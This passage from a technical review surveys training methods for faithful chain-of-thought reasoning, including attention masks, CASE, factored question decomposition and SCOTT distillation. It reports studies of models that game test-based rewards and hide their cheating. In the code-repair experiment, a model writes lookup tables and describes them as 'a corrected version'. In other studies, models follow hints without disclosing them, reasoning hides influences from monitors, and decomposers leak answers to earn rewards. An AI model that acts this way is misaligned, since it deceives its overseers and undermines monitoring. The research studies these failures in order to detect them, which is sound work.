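KL-DE is unreliable when the model is nearly certain. Suppose there are two options and masking the prompt swaps their probabilities. KL-DE is 0.08 if the model was 60% sure and 6.9 if it was 99.9% sure, although the answer flips in both cases. If the model was 99.9% sure and masking makes it 99.999% sure of the other option, KL-DE rises to 11.5, but a reader would see no difference. Reinforcement learning tends to make models very sure of their answers. On a model that Jia and colleagues had trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's uncertainty, while Grad-DE varied much more smoothly. Gradients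 also shrink as a model becomes certain, but Grad-DE is a ratio, so shrinkage that affects all tokens equally cancels out.

They validated the metrics on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Four language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient metrics ranked the two models in the same order, while KL-Nec, which masks the reasoning instead of the prompt, ranked them in the opposite order. This agreement is weak evidence for the entropy and gradient metrics, since a metric that ranked two models at random would be right half the time.

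Grad-DE is also a poor way to evaluate FACT in particular. For a small disturbance, FACT's training loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the summed size of the gradients at the prompt. In these experiments FACT disturbs the embeddings, so it directly reduces the numerator of Grad-DE.

### Arithmetic, code repair and general maths

The first experiment uses Gemma3-1B and the arithmetic problems described earlier, where copying the professor's guess is enough for 75% accuracy. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. Most of the four interventions ended at about 75% overall accuracy, and all four made the hint appear in the reasoning much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model substantially more accurate on problems with a wrong guess, so it partly prevented the copying.

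A chain counts as "mentioning" the guess if the guessed number appears anywhere in it. Because the guess is usually right, a chain that works out the correct answer without using the guess will often contain that number too. In a less ambiguous test, Jia and colleagues changed the guess either in the prompt or in the chain, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random, and compared how far each edit moved the answer. With ordinary GRPO, edits to the prompt came to matter more and more. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, edits to the chain mattered about as much as edits to the prompt, or more. FACT helped less consistently.

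In the second experiment, Gemma3-4B receives a faulty program with some visible tests and earns a reward when its repaired program passes them. It can cheat by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input. The model learned to cheat under every training method. The pass rate on visible tests approached 100%, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

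The models differed in how often their reasoning showed the cheating. After ordinary GRPO, the model almost never wrote the table in its reasoning. It did so far more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, most consistently with CoT Gradient. A language model acting as judge found the same pattern, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma3 behaved similarly. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch much of this cheating, though the reasoning doesn't openly call it cheating. In the example that Jia and colleagues print, the reasoning of all three of these models first describes supposed bugs and then introduces the lookup table as "a corrected version".

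The gradient mask failed on this task. The model's reasoning mentioned its use of the tests about as rarely as with ordinary GRPO, possibly because the mask leaves the prompt visible during the update. Existing attention links still carry information from the tests to the answer tokens, and the later layers at those tokens can still learn to exploit it. The update mask removes that information, and CoT Gradient stops the answer tokens from shaping the weights.

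The third experiment is the best test of whether the effect generalises. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of maths problems, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They compared only ordinary GRPO and CoT Gradient. The two models were equally accurate without hints. They also followed wrong hints at about the same rate, so CoT Gradient did not make the model harder to mislead. But among answers that followed a hint, the reasoning became less likely to reveal the hint as ordinary GRPO training went on. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the chains of thought behind such answers contained the hint's value, and the share that explicitly acknowledged the hint stayed stable. This matters for monitoring, but a user who receives the wrong answer is no better off.

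### Training and masking together

*CASE* (Causal Alignment and Structural Enforcement) keeps the mask in use and adds supervised fine-tuning so that the model can cope with it. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the reasoning for four training sets of equal size:

| Training set | Prompt | Reasoning | Answer | Loss on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | Correct | Correct | Reasoning and answer |
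| Counterfactual reasoning | Original | Leads to a different answer | That answer | Answer only |
| Biased prompt | Adds "An MIT professor believes the answer is …", with a wrong option | Correct | Correct | Answer only |
| Empty prompt | Question removed | Correct | Correct | Answer only |

Writing P′ for the biased prompt, and C′ and A′ for the counterfactual reasoning and its answer, the loss for one question is

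− log p(C | P) − log p(A | P, C) − log p(A′ | P, C′) − log p(A | P′, C) − log p(A | ∅, C).

The last three terms leave out the reasoning tokens because including them would also teach the model to write arguments for wrong answers, a problem that earlier work on counterfactual rationales has to handle in other ways. As a result, the model learns to ignore the professor's hint once it has sound reasoning in its context, but nothing here trains it to write an unbiased chain of thought when the prompt contains a hint.

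*CASE* supports the loss with information theory. For instance, the empty-prompt term maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between reasoning and answer:

I(C; A) ≥ H(A) + E[log p(A | ∅, C)].

But C and A in this bound come from the training set, so I(C; A) is fixed before training starts. A better model brings the right-hand side closer to that fixed value. Training therefore teaches the model to predict answers from the training set's chains, which is useful, but the bound doesn't cover chains the model writes itself.

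In use, the model writes its reasoning normally, and the mask applies once the answer begins. Multiple-choice options stay visible because the model needs them to pick a letter. For true/false questions, the mask hides only 80% of the question's tokens and leaves the claim being judged visible.

The experiments test three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) on four question sets (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA), giving twelve combinations. Four tests measure how often the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning, when the reasoning stops early, when counterfactual reasoning replaces the original, and when a different question replaces the original but the reasoning stays the same. The last score should be low and the others high. The overall score is the geometric mean of the first three scores and 1 minus the last.

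By this measure the method beat the untuned model and three earlier fine-tuning methods in all twelve combinations. *CASE* reports an average relative gain of 37% over the best alternative in each combination. The gain depended heavily on the task. For Qwen3-8B it was 66% on ARC-Challenge and 8% on LogiQA. Average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as the average for the most accurate alternative in each combination. On ARC-Easy, Llama took 4.6 seconds per question with the method and 3.1 seconds untuned.

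Separate results for the training and the mask show where the gain came from. These are averages over the twelve combinations:

| | Untuned | Training only | Mask only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| Dots replace reasoning | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning stops early | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
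| Different question (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Overall | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The mask alone produced more than half of the overall gain in ten of the twelve combinations. Training alone left the model below its untuned score in seven of them. This training improved accuracy and made the model follow whatever reasoning it was given, but the model could also answer more often without any reasoning. Perhaps practice on correct answers made it better at the questions themselves.

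As with the bottleneck, much of the mask's benefit in the first two tests is automatic, because the answer tokens have little other information to use once the reasoning is gone. A model can also score well on these tests by producing broken output. On StrategyQA, whose questions are all true or false, the tuned Qwen3-8B changed its answer in 99.8% of cases when dots replaced the reasoning. A model that guessed would have kept its old answer about half the time, so many of the new answers were probably neither "true" nor "false". The untuned model had the same problem, changing its answer in 92.6% of cases.

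The transfer results need the same caution, because the mask works on any question, whatever the training data. After training on one question set and testing on another, the method averaged 0.650 over six combinations, compared with 0.366 for the untuned models. None of the three earlier methods beat the untuned average. With the mask but no training, the three models scored 0.627, 0.580 and 0.647 on ARC-Easy. After training on StrategyQA, with the mask still on, they scored 0.614, 0.626 and 0.696, so the training itself transferred slightly for two models and not at all for Llama.

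### Learned masks and memorised answers

A mask can also measure which reasoning tokens an answer relies on. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) slightly suppresses attention to every reasoning token, then adjusts the suppression of each token over 200 steps to make the correct answer probable again. The tokens that need their attention back are the ones the answer relied on. A reward based on this mask, added to the usual outcome reward in GRPO, is meant to favour chains made of such tokens. The printed formula does the reverse, giving 1 to a token that stays suppressed and 0 to one that regains full attention, so the sign is probably a mistake.

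With Llama-3.2-3B, the chains were 44% shorter on GSM8K and 46% shorter on MMLU than after training on the outcome reward alone. The share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts hardly changed. On GSM8K, the shorter chains also contained a higher proportion of numbers and symbols. In this April 2026 version, Höth and colleagues leave tests of faithfulness to later work. They also don't compare the method with a simple length penalty, which might have removed the same words.

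Hiding the prompt does little to stop a model from using memorised answers. The model can retrieve an answer from its weights while it reads the question, then write reasoning that leads to that answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* that this distorts reinforcement learning, because a memorised answer earns the same reward as one the model worked out. Their method, FARL, alternates GRPO with unlearning steps that make the model less likely to produce the memorised answer to a training question.

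They trained R1-Llama-8B on 1,353 maths and logic questions from MMLU. To test the result, they fine-tuned each model to memorise a wrong answer to a question, then gave it reasoning that ended with an expert recommending a different wrong answer.

| Training | Gave the memorised answer (%) | Gave the recommended answer (%) | Accuracy, maths and logic (%) | Accuracy, other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
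| None | 38.1 | 37.8 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| GRPO | 26.2 | 25.9 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| FARL | 23.4 | 19.7 | 89.1 | 75.7 |

GRPO alone produced most of the fall in memorised answers, and the unlearning steps added 2.8 points. The recommended-answer column is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues count a lower number as better because it means the model stuck to its original reasoning, but the necessity tests described earlier give a worse score to a model that ignores a change to its reasoning. The added sentence contradicts everything before it, so a model could resist it either by reading its chain carefully or by ignoring the chain.

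### What the reasoning tokens carry besides words

*CASE* acknowledges that the prompt can still influence the answer through the internal states at the reasoning tokens, and all the attention masks leave this route open. Those states may even contain the answer when the written reasoning doesn't, so a person or monitor reading only the words could miss it.

Training could make this worse. The update mask rewards any way of getting the answer from the reasoning tokens, including storing it in their states without writing it in the text. CoT Gradient concentrates learning on those states. As an analogy, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) traced a change that reinforcement learning had made to a model's responses through the attention heads that look at an empty thinking block. The block contains only markers and line breaks, so its text can't explain the change.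 The change came from training and not from a particular question, but it shows that an answer can draw on the states of tokens that have no readable content.

The test with a different question gives a rough idea of how much prompt information takes this route. The reasoning text stays the same and the answer tokens can't attend to the new question, so apart from the options and random variation in sampling, the new question can influence the answer only through the states. The answer changed in 0.2% of cases for Llama on ARC-Easy, and in no more than 5% for any model on either ARC set, so the reasoning text seems to determine the answer on those questions.

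The results look different on StrategyQA, where a side experiment with Llama in *CASE* varied how much of the question the mask hid. Changing the question should have affected fewer answers as more of it was hidden, but the share of changed answers rose from 23% with no mask to 48% at the usual setting and 65% with the whole question hidden. *CASE* attributes this to the difficulty of giving a true/false verdict without the claim. Random variation alone can't explain the 65%, because two independent true/false guesses from the same distribution disagree at most half the time. Either many answers were invalid, or information about the new question was leaking through the states.

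As a direct check on Llama after the same training, *CASE* deleted the question once the reasoning was complete and recomputed the states from the words alone. Accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 93.8% on ARC-Easy and from 86.8% to 85.6% on ARC-Challenge, so the original states added little information beyond the words and options. *CASE* also reports much lower faithfulness without the question, 0.374 instead of 0.646 on ARC-Easy, but those scores are hard to believe. Replacing the question changed the answer in 20% of cases, which shouldn't happen if the question is gone, so perhaps the tests put it back.

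The evidence for Jia and colleagues' methods is encouraging but indirect. In their arithmetic test, editing the prompt also altered the states at the reasoning tokens, yet after training with CoT Gradient or either mask, it affected the answer no more than editing the written reasoning did. Grad-DE also captures influence through those states, because the gradient follows every path from the prompt to the answer, and it fell steadily with CoT Gradient on DAPO-Math. A separate model that read only the written reasoning also became more certain of the answer, so the text contained more of the information needed to reach it. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the trained model would still give the same answers if its states were recomputed from that text.

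## Training question decomposers without losing the factored structure

Factored decomposition splits the work between separate contexts that exchange only text, so information cannot pass between them through the model's internal states, as it still can with attention masks.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

A decomposer reads the question and writes subquestions. Each answerer receives one subquestion and nothing else. A recomposer then reads the subquestions with their answers and gives the final answer. All three can be the same language model with different prompts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether The Shins became a band before Paramore did. One answerer dates The Shins to 1996, another dates Paramore to 2004, and the recomposer answers yes. A subquestion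 can also refer to an earlier answer, which the decomposer fills in before sending the subquestion out.

In an ordinary chain of thought, a model that has already settled on "no" could misdate one of the bands to fit. An answerer that receives only "When did Paramore form?" has no way of knowing which date would favour "no". Write Q for the question, qᵢ for a subquestion and aᵢ for its answer. If the subquestions don't refer to one another,

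p(a₁, …, aₙ | Q, q₁, …, qₙ) = p(a₁ | q₁) × … × p(aₙ | qₙ).

Q doesn't appear on the right, so a remark the user adds, such as "I think the answer is no", can reach an answerer only if the decomposer copies it into a subquestion.

The final answer must then depend on the subanswers, unless the recomposer can get it from somewhere else. The decomposer might work out the answer and write it into a subquestion. The recomposer might also work it out itself, since in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' version it receives the original question and could recall both dates from its weights. Hiding the question from the recomposer would make it a bottleneck reader like those described earlier, but the decomposer would then also have to pass on an instruction for combining the subanswers, such as "Is the first year earlier than the second?"

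### Results from prompting alone

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prompted an assistant model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, with worked examples instead of training it. They tested it on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. They also tested a version in which the model writes the subquestions and subanswers in a single context, which separates the effect of the format from the effect of answering each subquestion in its own context.

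| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Most of the gain on the mistake test came with the decomposition format. The other two gains required answering the subquestions in separate contexts, and decomposition in a single context made the model easier to sway than ordinary chain of thought did. The remaining 9.2-point loss probably arises at the last step, where the recomposer reads the question. None of the reasoning mentioned the suggestion.

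Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, and only 2.1 points more accurate than the same model answering from worked examples without reasoning. One cause Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed was that the decomposer sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, then repeated them when no answer came back. They were unsure how training would affect the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, but thought a model trained to answer through decomposition might do better on both. This is plausible, since a model could probably learn to write self-contained subquestions with practice.

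### Rewarding the decomposer for correct answers

The simplest training signal is whether the final answer is correct. Let D be the decomposer, with weights θ, S the answerer, R the recomposer and Y the correct answer. The objective is to choose θ to maximise

E[ 1[A = Y] ], with q ~ D_θ(· | Q), aᵢ ~ S(· | qᵢ) and A ~ R(· | q, a),

where q and a stand for all the subquestions and subanswers. S and R stay frozen, so the gradient passes through the decomposer's own tokens only:

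E[ 1[A = Y] ∇log D_θ(q | Q) ].

Training all three together would risk their developing a private code, as with a bottleneck's writer and reader. Freezing also saves compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training for systems in which one model delegates work to others, describes frozen sub-agents as the most common arrangement, with the drawback that they never improve. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead trains the main agent and its sub-agents jointly.

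In an invented example, Ana buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, Ben buys 4 boxes of 16, and the question is how many more pens Ben has than Ana. The recomposer can't see this question and follows a combining instruction from the decomposer, such as "subtract the first answer from the second". The decomposer makes four attempts, whose rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

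| Subquestions | Subanswers | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many pens are in 5 boxes of 12? How many are in 4 boxes of 16? | 60, 64 | 4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| How many pens does Ana have? How many does Ben have? | Unknown, unknown | None | 0 | −1.73 |
| The whole question, copied | 4 | 4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Ben has 4 more pens than Ana. How many more does he have? | 4 | 4 | 1 | +0.58 |

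The second attempt makes the error that Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw, and the reward strongly discourages it. But the update reinforces the last two attempts as much as the honest one, and could reinforce them more if the answerer were less reliable. For example, an answerer that gets each multiplication right 95% of the time gets both right only about 90% of the time. If it solves the whole question 93% of the time, copying the whole question is the better strategy.

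### How the structure erodes, and what would catch it

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, ran into the leak in the last row. They trained a 4-billion-parameter "refiner" to rewrite maths questions for frozen solver models that see only the rewritten version. This is close to the objective above, with one rewritten question in place of several subquestions. Without a penalty, accuracy on held-out questions rose early in training and later fell, which they attribute to the refiner putting answers into its rewrites. Their penalty applies when

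PPL(Y | Q) / PPL(Y | Q′) > τ,

where Q′ is the rewritten question, τ is a threshold, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a judge model finds the correct answer. Dropping the penalty lowered the accuracy of the smallest solver from 61.6% to 59.4% on GSM-Plus, a set of varied maths problems.

A good rewrite also makes the answer less surprising, so no threshold cleanly separates leaks from help. In one of their examples, a question about the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 becomes a request to sum the series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. The refiner has already done part of the work by finding the end points. A more direct check for a decomposer is to blank out the subanswers and ask a model for the final answer from the subquestions alone. That model has to be weak, because a strong one could multiply 5 by 12 and 4 by 16 itself. Searching the subquestions for the answer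 string would fail the honest attempt here, because the answer, 4, is also the number of boxes Ben buys.

Copying the whole question calls for a check on how the subanswers divide the work. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, provide one for a model that checks claims against a document by asking and answering its own questions. A judge model predicts the verdict from all the answers, then again with one answer removed:

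| Verdict with all answers | Verdict with one removed | Score for that question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | +½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

The reward for the whole decomposition is the lowest score among its questions. In the pens example, the honest attempt would score 1, because neither 60 nor 64 gives the difference without the other. A copy of the original question paired with an irrelevant subquestion would score ½, because removing the irrelevant one changes nothing. A copy by itself would score 1, so the check also needs the minimum of two subquestions that Roy Dipta and colleagues require. They also use a checklist to mark down questions that combine several claims. Before settling on this design, they asked the judge how relevant each question was, and it gave nearly every question about 0.9.

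Using weaker answerers would remove much of the incentive to copy the whole question, since they couldn't solve it. Zhou and colleagues adjust the solver's strength during training. The next round uses a weaker solver for a question if every rewrite of it led to a correct answer, and a stronger one if every rewrite failed. Without this adjustment, accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 fell from 54.0% to 48.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, which wasn't used in the training.

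Now suppose the recomposer is given the pens question and can do the arithmetic. It answers 4 after all four attempts, even the one with no usable subanswers. Every attempt gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the decomposer learns nothing. Freezing the recomposer doesn't help if it already ignores the subanswers, and training it for accuracy would teach it to ignore them whenever it does better without them. Hiding the question from the recomposer prevents this. If the question has to stay visible, a developer can change 60 to 58 and check that the answer moves from 4 to 6.

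*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) applies a softer check to a system that researches a topic along several branches and then writes a report. Part of the system's reward is the share of each branch's words that reappear in the report. This check would detect a system that discards its branches when writing the report, but not one that repeats their words but reaches its conclusion some other way.

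In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed a related collapse during training. They studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent writes steps and a reasoning agent carries them out, with a reward for the final answer only. To measure an agent's influence, they suppressed attention to one of its turns and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less. It often returned blanks or repeated the plan while the planning agent solved the problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

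One cause was that the loss divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. Other things being equal, each turn in a two-turn attempt gets twice the weight of a turn in a four-turn attempt, which favours attempts that skip the exchange. Removing the division helped only partly. The two agents share a context and weights, and both are trained, so isolated and frozen answerers might behave differently. But a planner that does the reasoning agent's work is much like a decomposer that writes the answer into a subquestion.

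### What researchers have trained

The earliest of these methods had no accuracy reward to exploit. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (2020) starts with one collection of hard questions and another of simple ones. For each hard question Q, it retrieves the simple questions s₁, …, sₙ that maximise

Σᵢ f(Q, sᵢ) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ f(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where f measures similarity. The retrieved questions therefore resemble the hard question but not each other. A model then learns to produce such sets from the hard question. Since the training targets come from an existing collection, nobody has written them to smuggle in an answer.

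Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, instead distilled question decomposition from a larger model. GPT-3.5 wrote up to three subquestions per question, and the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna learned to imitate them. In a second version, they trained Vicuna only on the decompositions that led GPT-3.5 to the correct answer, which amounts to one round of training with the accuracy reward.

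| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K (maths) | DROP (reading) | Bamboogle (two-part questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, distilled | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| Vicuna, distilled and screened | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, distilled | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Small models evidently learn to decompose questions much more easily than they learn to solve them. But the method isn't factored, because the solver sees the passage, the original question and all the subquestions at once. On GSM8K, replacing GPT-3.5's subquestions with those from a Vicuna model not trained to decompose lowered the score by only 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues found that Vicuna's subquestions were often unhelpful, so the solver may have relied mostly on the original question.

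*Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (Juneja, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train a 13-billion-parameter decomposer, which reads a frozen solver's failed attempt and writes subproblems to guide its next one. On the algebra dataset AQuA, accuracy rose from 41.6% with ordinary chain of thought to 54.5%, compared with 45.4% with a prompted GPT-3.5 as the decomposer. The solver sees the original question again before giving its final answer. Besides correctness, the reward has four terms, one of which is the share of the question's entities that the subproblems mention. A subproblem that copied the whole question would get the maximum score on that term. *LM²* (2024) trains its decomposer in a similar way, and its solver sees the earlier subquestions and their answers.

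*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that, for maths word problems, feedback on final answers is enough to make those answers accurate and needs fewer labels than feedback on the steps. But to reduce mistakes in the reasoning, developers need feedback on the steps or something that approximates it. By the same logic, a decomposer trained only for accurate final answers may not learn to write sound subquestions.

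Several systems from 2025 and 2026 reward more than the final answer. *ParallelSearch* (2025) adds reward terms for splitting a query into parts and for the number of searches. *E³-Orch* (2026) keeps the executing models frozen and rewards the orchestrator for performance, low cost and plans that the executors can carry out. *COLLATOR* (2026) changes one field of an orchestrator's plan at a time and credits that field with the difference in reward. Making the same comparison for subquestions would show which ones the result depended on, but it would require extra runs. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) trains a decomposer for the task of inferring a program from inputs and outputs. A frozen program-writing model scores each proposed subgoal against the decomposer's default choice, which made training about 30% slower than imitation alone.

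Hussain and colleagues go furthest in removing the incentive to leak. They first train the planner, rewarding each plan only for its coverage of a list of points, the variety of its searches and the shape of its graph. They then train the answerer with the planner fixed. The planner gains nothing by solving the problem, because its reward never depends on the answer. It could still pad its plans, since the score for k searches is 1 − 1/k and every extra search adds a little. The trained system beat comparable open models by 5.1 to 8.0 points on long-form benchmarks.

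Checks on structure needn't reduce accuracy. Roy Dipta and colleagues' model reached 86.3% on nine benchmarks similar to its training data and 69.8% on two others, compared with 83.3% and 68.5% for the untrained model with chain of thought. Training without the reward that removes one answer at a time barely changed accuracy on the nine but cut it to 65.0% on the other two. However, the trained model writes its questions, answers and verdict in one context with the document in view, so it may not have used the answers to reach its verdict. The reward shows only that a judge could reach the verdict from them, which is a form of sufficiency.

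These training studies report accuracy, cost or the quality of the final text. Zhang and colleagues also measured one agent's influence on the next, but their agents shared a context. None of the studies appears to have trained a decomposer with isolated answerers and then tested faithfulness, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues' proposal is still untested. Researchers could test it directly by training their decomposer on the accuracy reward and repeating the mistake, truncation and suggestion tests before and after training.

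## Teaching the answer to follow a changed rationale

Bottlenecks, masks and factored decomposition all limit what the answering model can see. Supervised fine-tuning can instead leave the question visible and change the training examples. Ordinary distillation pairs each question with one rationale and one answer, so the student can ignore the rationale. If the same question also appears with a second rationale that leads to a different answer, the student can't fit both examples using the question alone, which is meant to make it use the rationale.

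With C′ and A′ again standing for the counterfactual rationale and the wrong answer it supports, the loss on the two answers is

− log p(A | P, C) − log p(A′ | P, C′).

A student that follows the rationale can bring this loss close to zero. If the student uses only the question, it gives the same probabilities with both rationales, so its loss on a yes/no question is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, which it reaches by giving each answer a probability of 0.5.

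### How SCOTT makes the two rationales

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a distillation method based on this idea. The teacher is GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and the student is T5-3B (3 billion). The teacher is prompted with a few worked examples, then a new question and its correct answer, and generates a rationale for that answer.

Teacher models often write poor rationales. Of 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions with unstated reasoning steps, 42 added nothing to the question and 37 didn't justify the answer. A student model trained on such pairs learns that the rationale and the answer have little to do with each other.

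SCOTT's remedy is contrastive decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token t, given the question, the answer and the rationale so far, w. Contrastive decoding adds a bonus for tokens that the correct answer makes more probable,

G(t) = log [ p(t | P, A, w) / p(t | P, A′, w) ],

and picks the token with the highest log p(t | P, A, w) + G(t). Here A′ is either an empty string or a wrong answer. A remark that would fit any answer gets no bonus.

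The teacher generates a counterfactual rationale by the same procedure, but with a randomly chosen wrong answer presented as correct. The student is then trained to give that wrong answer when this rationale is supplied in place of its own. As in *CASE*, the loss on these examples covers only the answer tokens. On ordinary examples, it also covers the rationale.

The student therefore has two tasks. Wang and colleagues worried that it would confuse the two, so they put the keyword [Factual] or [Counterfactual] at the start of both the input and the output to show which task applies. The total loss is the sum of the two tasks' losses.

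### One question from start to finish

One of their examples asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The correct answer is no. Suppose the teacher is choosing the first word of its rationale, with these invented probabilities:

| First word | Probability if told "no" | Probability if told "yes" | log p | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |
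| "Bending" | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.39 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Greedy decoding picks "The", and contrastive decoding picks "Bending". The real outputs differed similarly. With greedy decoding, the teacher wrote that the back is a body part, not a fruit. With contrastive decoding against a wrong answer, it wrote that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain couldn't pick strawberries.

The student then trains on two examples. The counterfactual rationale here is invented.

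| | Ordinary example | Counterfactual example |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | [Factual] | [Counterfactual] |
| Rationale | The spine supports the body. With back pain, a person could not pick strawberries. | Gentle exercise eases back pain. Picking strawberries is gentle exercise, so it would be pleasant. |
| Answer | No | Yes |
| Loss on | Rationale and answer | Answer only |

The student can fit this pair without following an argument. Both rationales end with something close to the answer, so copying the last clause is enough. Contrastive decoding may make this worse, because few words are as specific to an answer as the answer itself. If "No" had a probability of 0.10 when the teacher was told "no" and 0.001 when it was told "yes", its total would be 2.30, well above the total for "Bending".

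More recent work treats such tokens as a fault. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, also show a teacher the correct answer when it can't solve a problem alone. They found that the teacher may then justify an answer of 36 by pointing out that the reference answer is 36. Their filter gives each step the score

perplexity of the step / (uncertainty about the answer after the step + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A surprising step that suddenly makes the answer almost certain gets a high score. They discard the repaired solutions with the worst peaks, for example the top 20%. The filter skips the last two steps, where a solution normally states its answer.

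Contrastive decoding did improve SCOTT's rationales. Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales from each decoding method:

| Decoding | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 65% | 48% |
| Contrast with an empty answer | 77% | 58% |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 82% | 63% |

Agreement between the annotators was only fair, and even with the best method, more than a third of the rationales, all written for correct answers, did not adequately support the answer. The counterfactual rationales were probably worse, because a false answer is usually harder to defend, and each bad one teaches the student to give a wrong answer for no stated reason. Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, guard against this problem in a related method that edits the reading passage instead of the rationale. They check whether the teacher gives the intended new answer and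 whether the edited passage makes that answer more predictable, and drop passages that fail.

### What SCOTT's tests found

Wang and colleagues used four question sets: CommonsenseQA (five options), StrategyQA, CREAK (true/false), and QASC (eight options). They measured faithfulness with LAS, the score by Hase and colleagues described earlier, using T5-large to predict the student's answer. The formula they print leaves out the adjustment for leakage, so a rationale that states its answer scores high.

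Wang and colleagues plot the scores without listing the values. GPT-NeoX, prompted to reason before answering, often scored much lower than the distilled students. Students that learned from contrastive rationales generally scored higher than those that learned from greedy or human ones, and counterfactual training raised the scores further. All the distilled students had similar accuracy, though those that learned from human rationales were slightly more accurate. Wang and colleagues think these students relied on links between question and answer and paid less attention to the rationale.

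Larger students were more accurate but had lower faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at answering without the rationale. The scoring method may also contribute to the lower scores. If a student is usually right, T5-large can often predict its answer from the question alone, so seeing the rationale improves its predictions less.

The editing tests are better evidence of dependence. On CommonsenseQA and CREAK, Wang and colleagues randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale and had the student answer from the damaged text. The student trained on human rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Students trained on contrastive rationales lost more, and those that also had counterfactual training lost the most. In the opposite test, the students received better rationales, which the teacher had written after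 being given the correct answer. Counterfactual training also increased the gain from these rationales, so correcting such a student's reasoning would be more likely to correct its answers.

### Training for doubt, and training a separate reader

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier project with the same lead author, trained the answering model to become less confident when its rationale was bad, rather than to give a different answer. A frozen GPT-NeoX writes one rationale for each answer option without being told which is correct, so it doesn't have to pick an answer early. T5-base, with 220 million parameters, then scores each option using the question and that option's rationale.

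During training, PINTO also hides the rationales or replaces 30% of their tokens. For these damaged versions the target is

(1 − ε) × (all probability on the correct answer) + ε × (equal probability on every option).

With five options and an ε of 0.5, the correct answer would have a target probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. The correct answer still has the highest target, so the model is still trained to find it without a usable rationale.

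| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA LAS | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | OpenBookQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
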